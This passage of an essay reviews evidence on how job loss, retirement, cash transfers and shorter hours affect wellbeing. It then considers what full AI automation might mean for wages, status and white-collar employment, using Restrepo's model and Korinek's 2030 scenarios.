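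In the year after displacement, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 4 men in 1,000 would normally have died, 6 to 8 did. Twenty years later the rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that excess lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose one to one and a half years of life. Firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers first, so the economists also compared the entire workforces of shrinking firms, including the men who stayed, with those of other firms, and found similar results.

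This study is better evidence of the harm from losing a good job than of harm from joblessness itself, though Marinescu cites it as a sign of the latter. Displacement had no significant effect on the men's long-run employment, but it cut their long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could explain 50 to 75 percent of the lasting rise in deaths, and less stable earnings another 20 to 25 percent. The loss of work might explain more of the first-year jump in deaths, but income also fell most sharply then, and some men may have lost their health insurance.

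European studies disagree about whether losing a job raises the risk of death. Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed had higher death rates for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no effect. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that a firm's closure in the Netherlands raised older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, apparently through stress and changes in how they lived. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on men displaced near retirement age, who had fewer years of earnings to lose and could call themselves retired.

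### What a job supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda later drew on what she had seen in Marienthal to argue that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in some shared purpose, status, and a reason to be active. Hobbies and volunteering can supply them too, but she thought they seldom did so regularly enough to replace a job.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test the theory. The figures below show how many standard deviations higher employed people scored than the others. A gap of 1 means the typical employed person scored higher than about 84 percent of the other group.

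| | Ahead of unemployed people | Ahead of retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure for the day | 0.59 | No clear gap |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Retired people lacked all five, taken together, about as much as unemployed people did. Retirement usually isn't as bad as unemployment, so that lack alone doesn't seem enough to make people miserable. Retired people had much better finances than unemployed people, and nearly as much status as people with jobs. The comparison is rough because few studies included retired people, and because retired people are older and may see fewer people for that reason.

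When Paul and colleagues used money and the five other benefits together to predict mental health across the combined studies, money mattered slightly more than any of the others. Purpose, structure and status followed, while contact and activity added little. The result for money contradicts Jahoda, who thought that modern welfare states had made the loss of pay less important. Together, the six benefits accounted for 19 percent of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and a depressed person may well describe the same day as emptier than someone else would.

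Homemakers did not differ reliably from employed people on any of the measures, which fits what the Marienthal researchers saw among the women there. But Paul and colleagues point out that many homemakers today are on parental leave and have a job to return to.

### Unemployed people who retire

Long-term unemployed people in Germany are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, yet their days feel about as good. Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann reported in 2010 that unemployed people felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things. But they spent the hours when others were at work on activities more enjoyable than work, and the two differences canceled out. Their dissatisfaction therefore seems to come less from what they do each day than from how they judge their lives.

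Retirement offers a way to test whether unemployed people are unhappy because they are expected to work. An unemployed person who retires still has no job and has much the same income, but is no longer expected to work. If that expectation caused the unhappiness, life satisfaction should rise. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, looked for such a rise in annual interviews with the same Germans from 1984 to 2009.

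The 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment rose from an average of 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 2,100 people who retired from a job stayed at 7.2, so retirement closed roughly a third of the gap. After allowing for health, income and other circumstances, unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from jobs. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in life gained almost nothing, perhaps because others had put less pressure on them to have a job.

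In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists describe their research, the three add that marriage raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points. They also found that when unemployed people retired, their life satisfaction returned to the level they had reported before losing their jobs. Most of the remaining gap between the two groups probably already existed, since the unemployed group had less schooling, lower incomes and worse health.

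Relief from job hunting could explain part of the gain. Men who had been actively looking for work gained nearly 0.7 points, and they had escaped both the pressure to have a job and the weekly applications and rejections. A pension is also more secure than a benefit that officials can cut. The sample includes only people who said they did not intend to work again, and those who could not accept retirement might have gained less. But it is unlikely that the gain arose because people retired when their lives were already improving. German rules forced many benefit recipients to claim a pension as soon as they qualified, and Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain among people whose retirement was outside their control.

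Other researchers have compared places where people put different weight on having a job. The economist Andrew Clark found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in regions with high unemployment, where being out of work is less unusual. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive found a smaller gap in parts of Switzerland where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits. Neither result is conclusive. In Clark's study, for example, high unemployment may also have narrowed the gap by making people with jobs worry about losing them.

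### Retiring from a job

Although average satisfaction stayed steady among people who retired from jobs, 31 percent of those in the German survey became more satisfied in the year they retired and 31 percent became less satisfied.

Some retired people also gain a sense of purpose. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) followed about 8,100 Americans. People who feel aimless or ill may retire early, which would distort a simple comparison of retired people with workers. The researchers therefore used the ages at which Americans become eligible for public pensions, because reaching them leads many people to retire whatever their state of mind. Retirement raised people's sense of purpose considerably, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. Stevenson contrasts this group with highly educated workers, who more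 often rely on their jobs for purpose.

Crafts estimates that British men entering adulthood in 2011 could expect about 16 years of retirement, so the good results cover a large part of life. But people may respect retirement because they see it as a reward for decades of work. If a retired person's standing depended on having worked until the end, long unemployment just before retirement should keep hurting them afterwards. Hetschko and colleagues found that it did not. Still, Germans who retired early because of unemployment needed at least 15 years of pension insurance, so the study cannot show how people would feel if they had never worked.

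### Money without a job attached

Lottery winners can afford to work less, and chance decides who wins. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1 percent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor less a year, a much smaller drop than if they had given up work. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain had not faded. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

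Extra money seems to do less for health. Sullivan and von Wachter cite an early Swedish lottery study that linked higher income to better health, but a much larger one that Cesarini and colleagues published in 2016 found almost no effect on adults' death rates. This is some reason to doubt that lower earnings caused most of the later deaths among the Pennsylvania men. But losing income may do more harm than a windfall does good, because a family that loses pay still has bills based on the old salary.

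A guaranteed income is closer to what governments might offer if jobs disappeared. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, raising their household income by about 40 percent on average. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labor force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

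Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported on the same people in *Does Income Affect Health?*. Receiving $1,000 a month improved their stress and mental health in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second, and their physical health did not improve. Marinescu concludes that replacing people's income may not replace what jobs contribute to their wellbeing. The trial is only indirect evidence for that, because most participants kept working and all of them knew the money would stop after three years.

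### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

To learn what work adds beyond income, researchers need to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), a study in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, who had fled mass killings in Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. They recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks and randomly assigned them, by neighborhood, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

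The comparison group received 50 taka a week, about 60 cents, for answering a five-minute survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The work group earned an average of 450 taka a week for about three days of work. Four times each working day, they marked a sheet of pictures to record what 15 of their neighbors were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that the information would help aid organizations plan their services.

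Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar outcomes into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 points relative to the comparison group, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Life satisfaction, however, rose in both the work and cash groups. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which people cannot easily fake to please an employer. At the end, 66 percent of workers were willing to give up a payment to keep working for a while without pay.

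Jahoda's list does not explain these gains very well. Some workers received a calendar showing all their working days in advance, but the added structure made no difference. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who received cash, and people who had spent the most time idle each day did not benefit more than others.

Standing in the family seems to have mattered more. The researchers asked people to rank their own value to their family, with its most valued member as a 10. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received cash without one. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Hussam and colleagues suggest that a man expected to support a family may experience a cash payment as a handout. Like the German explanation, this one relies on a social norm. But workers' wellbeing also fell a little with each day since they had last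 worked, so the benefit probably did not come only from holding the title of worker.

Conditions in the camp were extreme. Screening questionnaires indicated depression in 78 percent of the participants, and few had anything else to do. Only about a third were women, all of whom had their husbands' permission to take part. The researchers warn against assuming that other jobs in other places would have the same effect.

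### How few hours are enough

The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week, and a British study suggests that roughly the same amount may be enough elsewhere. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that followed more than 70,000 people between 2009 and 2018. When people without paid work took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 percent on average. Longer hours brought no further improvement. Men's life satisfaction also rose with eight hours or fewer, but women's rose clearly only at about 20 hours.

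These people were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and some probably started working because they were recovering from depression, which would exaggerate the benefit of a small job. Eight hours of work a week may help by providing enough structure and company, or simply by letting someone answer "yes" when asked whether they have a job. If the second reason is the main one, the benefit depends on what other people think of unemployment, and it could change if most people worked that little.

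Trials of a four-day week cut hours among people who have full-time jobs. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025), in *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek*, studied 2,896 employees of 141 organizations in six countries, including Britain and the United States. The organizations reorganized their work and then cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Weekly hours fell by about five on average. Employees reported less burnout, higher job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. The 285 employees of 12 organizations that kept a five-day week reported no comparable change. Employees whose hours fell by eight or more a week gained the most.

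The organizations in the four-day-week trials had volunteered, and the employees knew that good results might make the free day permanent, so they had a reason to give favorable answers. They also kept their full salaries, unlike most of the women at Kellogg's in 1932, and nobody thought of them as unemployed. The trials tested nothing shorter than a four-day week, so the idea that one day of work a week would do as well still depends on surveys of people who found such jobs themselves.

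## Which lessons carry over to full automation

Farm workers, telephone operators and the unemployed villagers of Marienthal all lived in economies that needed most adults to work. So do people today, because AI replaces only part of what workers do. Full automation would end that need, so a historical lesson could hold for the next few years of AI and fail later. Each lesson depends on whether displaced people can find other work, how fast the change comes, who receives the gains, and whether employers still need people somewhere.

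### New wants and new work

Altman's bet on human drives depends on people continuing to want new things and pay one another to supply them. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made much the same argument in a May 2026 essay for the firm. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, George accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Farm machines eliminated about a third of American jobs, George writes, yet farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. After the spreadsheet arrived, the country lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

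Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it. Its figures are job counts, so they cannot show whether any bookkeeper became an analyst. In French's study, the farmhands displaced by tractors found other work, though it probably paid less than the work of men who had left by choice.

George is right that the amount of work is not fixed, but new wants create jobs only if people do the work of satisfying them. Suppose 40 of 100 workers farm and 60 do other work. Output per farm worker doubles while food sales rise by 20 percent, so farms need only 24 workers and the other 16 must find jobs elsewhere. If output per worker in other industries stays the same, those industries can hire all 16 once their sales grow by 27 percent. If machines do three-quarters of the work behind any extra sales, sales must grow by 107 percent,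 and if machines do all of it, no amount of growth will create jobs for the 16.

Displaced farm workers therefore needed both new consumer demand and industries that could expand only by hiring people. Factories and offices were such industries for much of the twentieth century. AI is now affecting offices first.

Other work is still available. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. It also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones (range 6 million to 16 million).

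They warn that this may be the largest transformation of the workforce in American history. Eleven million people are about 7 percent of American workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of change in the mix of occupations shows a shift of 8 percent in the decade to 1970, so only the upper end of McKinsey's range would clearly be larger. McKinsey's measure probably picks up more movement than the index because it uses narrower occupations.

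But changing occupations may be harder than it was for farm workers. Ramírez and colleagues find that only about one in seven displaced workers could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. A farmhand in 1915 could usually start at a factory without one.

### When machines can do the new work too

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role in production shrank and then disappeared after tractors arrived. Suppose a horse does hauling worth $400 a year and eats feed worth $300. If a tractor can do the same hauling for $200, the horse's work is worth only $200, less than its feed costs. Workers would be in the same position if machines pushed their wages below the cost of living, no matter how many new things people wanted.

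Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would set wages in such an economy. The model assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, or compute. It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing. A worker is then worth the compute that his or her work saves:

wage = value of what one unit of compute can produce × units of compute needed to do the same work

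Suppose that replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could produce $3 worth of something else. The bookkeeper's hour is then worth $30, and an employer would not pay more because a machine would be cheaper.

The wage stays at $30 even if the economy becomes a thousand times richer, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. If 100 such workers do work equivalent to 1,000 units of compute, and the economy also has 1,000 units of machine compute, the workers receive half of all income. If it has 99,000 units, they receive 1 percent and the owners of the compute receive the rest, though each worker still earns $30 an hour.

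Some economists reply that people would always keep the work that machines are relatively worst at, much as countries specialize when they trade. Restrepo accepts this only for some work. For example, if only people maintained power lines, the rest of the economy could not grow far before it ran short of maintenance, so it would be worth having machines do some of it too. Restrepo calls such tasks bottleneck work. Work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality, live performance or crafts, could stay entirely human. But its wages would be even lower relative to the cost of the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise machines would take it over.

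Restrepo does not expect total wages to fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers in this model could set up a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn what they did before. Horses had no such option, because farmers could earn more by using the land that fed the horses to grow food for sale.

The argument's weak point is that people also need land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them with a much richer economy. He replies that people own land as well as their labor, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise, but this would not help workers who rent.

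The published *Discussion* of the paper by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) points out another gap in Restrepo's guarantee, which compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already use machines that raise their pay, so they could lose from further automation and still earn more than they would without computers. The *Discussion* also notes that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job, as happened to inventory clerks. If a few owners of AI gained enough political power, they might also be able to pay workers less than their work is worth.

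The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects companies to automate each task only when a worker's wage has risen to the cost of replacing that worker, so pay changes gradually. If compute is plentiful and AI has not yet learned a task, companies automate the task as soon as it does. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way lose the extra pay they earned because only they could do it. Thompson and colleagues think high costs could delay automation for a long time. They cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the technology's cost halved every year. But that estimate is for image recognition and may not apply well to general-purpose AI, which a company can put to many uses.

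### Sharing a shorter week

Before full automation, machines could reduce the total hours that employers need without eliminating them. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week would then be almost the same thing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours. That total falls to 2,400 whether 40 of them lose their jobs or all 100 move to a three-day, 24-hour week.

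People would experience the two outcomes very differently, because long-term unemployment is associated with much lower life satisfaction, while even one day of paid work a week seems to protect mental health. So Tabarrok is right that how society shares the remaining hours of work could matter more than how many disappear.

American working hours have fallen by roughly 40 percent since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. But the decline took a century and a half, and unions, laws and the Depression helped bring it about.

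Sharing work is also hard to arrange, because people can cover each other's hours only if they can do the same job. If AI takes over much of software engineering but not nursing, an unemployed engineer cannot work two days of a nurse's week without years of training. Engineers could still share the remaining engineering work, but they would have to accept large pay cuts or persuade employers to pay the same for fewer hours.

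So far, employers seem to prefer more output to shorter hours. Michael Manos, the technology chief at Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth. The US head of the accounting firm KPMG expects to employ more people. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that tech workers who used AI felt busier and less able to switch off. These reports come from a few companies, and there is little sign yet that AI is changing average hours in either direction. But they fit the experience at Kellogg's, where the six-hour day lasted only as long as workers had the power to keep it. Tabarrok suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" by adding public holidays, much as European governments introduced paid vacations in the 1930s.

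Shorter hours cannot solve the problem under full automation, because wages would be a tiny share of income however people divided the work. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, instead wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The experiment in the Rohingya camps lends his proposal some support, because a job improved people's wellbeing more than the same amount of money without work. But workers there had reason to think their work was useful. A government would have to create jobs that people believed were useful, even though machines could do them at lower cost.

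### Rank and being needed

Money from compute could replace wages without replacing status or meaning, which are likely to fare differently. Rank is relative, so it would persist even amid abundance, and people can compete for it even at things that machines do better. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still follow the human championship.

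In 2026 theoretical computer science had to change how it ranked people. Researchers had built their reputations largely on proving theorems, and AI made new theorems much easier to prove. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining each one. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

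The same problem affects hiring. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

The changes shift credit from having a result to understanding it. The competition for status continued, and the number of submissions suggests that it intensified, though AI also made it easier to enter. The new ranking may not be fair, since a fluent speaker could outrank a deeper thinker. This case is also unusually favorable because universities were still paying these researchers, who could rewrite their own rules. Clerks had no committee that could decide to value something else when their diplomas stopped setting them apart.

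Being needed is harder to preserve. Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of today's workers quit, the economy would collapse, but in his model output would hardly change. Altman may be right that people would still enjoy the new jobs, but he must assume that enjoyment and a sense of purpose do not depend on anyone needing the result. That assumption is largely untested, because most workers today think their jobs are useful.

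Restrepo doubts that personal care is safe from this loss, because an AI therapist or doctor might lack a human touch and still be so much better that few parents would refuse it for a sick child. This argument is persuasive when people want a result, such as recovery from an illness, but less so when they want a particular person. For example, a child may want her grandmother to read to her even if someone else would read better.

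Stevenson, who has argued that women found other roles after appliances made housework feel less necessary, puts her hope in ties with friends and family. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarizes her essay in that volume as emphasizing care, creativity and connection, human capacities with more than economic value. Friends and families need people whatever happens to the economy. But the unemployed men of Marienthal had families and free time too, and they withdrew from life around them. Poverty explains some of that. German evidence on retirement suggests that more of it comes from the expectation that men should have a job. If so, the damage might fade once hardly anyone had a job, though perhaps not for people who had grown up with that expectation.

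Stephen Cave, who directs an institute on technology and humanity at Cambridge, warns against the "presentist fallacy", the assumption that current jobs are the best benchmark for meaningful activity. Most of those jobs have existed for only a few decades. Altman's imagined farmer made the same mistake about desk jobs, though customers did want those jobs done. Retirement is a closer test of living without being needed at work. Many retired people find purpose, but they had jobs for decades first.

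### White-collar jobs since 2023

AI might explain recent changes in the American labor market. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers found that employers were mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

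The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the comparison. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 2.3 million jobs in February, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. That period starts just after a deep recession, so its growth is faster than if the recession were included. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimates about 3 million for finance, information, and professional and business services, or about 2 million after a generous allowance for error. The estimates probably also cover somewhat different industries. All of them assume that the old trend would have continued, although growth in office work had to slow at some point.

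AI is unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline. In late 2025, more than two years after white-collar employment started to fall, only 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to census figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and companies correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. Economists at the bank RBC add in *Frozen job ladder* that a real break should show up in productivity. Output per hour grew by more than 3 percent a year when computers and the internet spread, but at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent in their latest quarterly figure.

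The evidence on young workers is more directly about AI. Researchers at Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also found that entry-level jobs grew where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries where AI is widespread, but hardly changed across the whole economy.

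Employers may also be changing what they ask of beginners. *AI upends entry-level job market, demanding senior skills from day one*, an article on the consultancy PwC's 2026 analysis of job advertisements, reports that the number of AI-exposed entry-level jobs requiring skills such as leadership and judgment grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while the number of comparable jobs without those requirements fell by 10 percent. This resembles what happened to accounting clerks, though advertisements may exaggerate the change, because employers can add "leadership" to a posting without changing the job.

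Other studies have found little effect on total employment. A survey-based paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that more than 90 percent of firms saw no impact from AI over the previous three years, and a Census Bureau study found that the firms reporting changes were split almost equally between increases and decreases. George cites both in the Andreessen Horowitz essay. Both results are compatible with the findings on young workers, since a group that small can lose jobs without much effect on the total.

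A loss of 700,000 jobs in three and a half years is about 0.6 percent a year, well below the roughly 2.5 percent that retirement alone could absorb. Most current workers can therefore stay, while new entrants find fewer openings. Earlier entrants could turn to expanding offices, and today's equivalent may be work outside offices. *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?* (Guastella, 2026) describes another Burning Glass analysis, which found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees had narrowed.

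### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether AI's effects will be modest or grow much larger. They modeled the economic outcomes of three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much time it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. In the modest scenario, AI creates one new task for every two it automates. In the substantial scenario it creates one for every four, and in the extreme scenario it creates none. In the model, "cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

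| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| National output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
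| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial and extreme scenarios differ most in speed. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 1.1 percent a year, and retirements could account for that decline if companies hired fewer young people. In the extreme scenario it falls by almost 7 percent a year, faster than farming's share of American workers fell after 1945, when many farmers quit farming in mid-career.

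Workers already in the affected jobs would suffer most in that case, and some are already poorly placed to adapt. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Aguirre that found 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and less able to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. It also found that many other exposed workers were well placed to adapt.

Economic growth alone would not compensate the losers. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income would fall from about 60 to 45 percent while output would be about a third higher. Owners of capital would receive the entire gain. Total pay in cognitive occupations would be 31 percent lower than without AI, and other workers would gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lost. Korinek and colleagues calculate that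 making up the cognitive workers' loss would take a transfer of about 9 percent of national output, which is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

The forecast for workers depends heavily on factors that nobody can measure well yet. In the extreme scenario, average wages could be anywhere from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher than without AI, depending on how easily companies can add computers and other capital. The effect on cognitive workers also depends on how quickly their pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, their wages end up 42 percent lower and hardly any of them are unemployed. If it barely moves, their wages are 3 percent higher but 24 percent are unemployed. The model does not include the option Tabarrok favors, which is to spread the loss by shortening everyone's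 week.

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. When they ran the respondents' answers about AI through the model, the median results came close to the substantial scenario. This is evidence of what the public expects, but it does not make the scenario more likely. Respondents disagreed widely, and about 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it.

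Even the extreme scenario is far from full automation. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Builders, nurses' aides and electricians therefore become scarcer as AI makes the economy richer, and their wages rise by a third. Displaced office workers could move into those jobs if they could get the training, much as farmers' children moved into offices. If robots could do that work too, the wage gains would disappear and employers would no longer need the displaced office workers.
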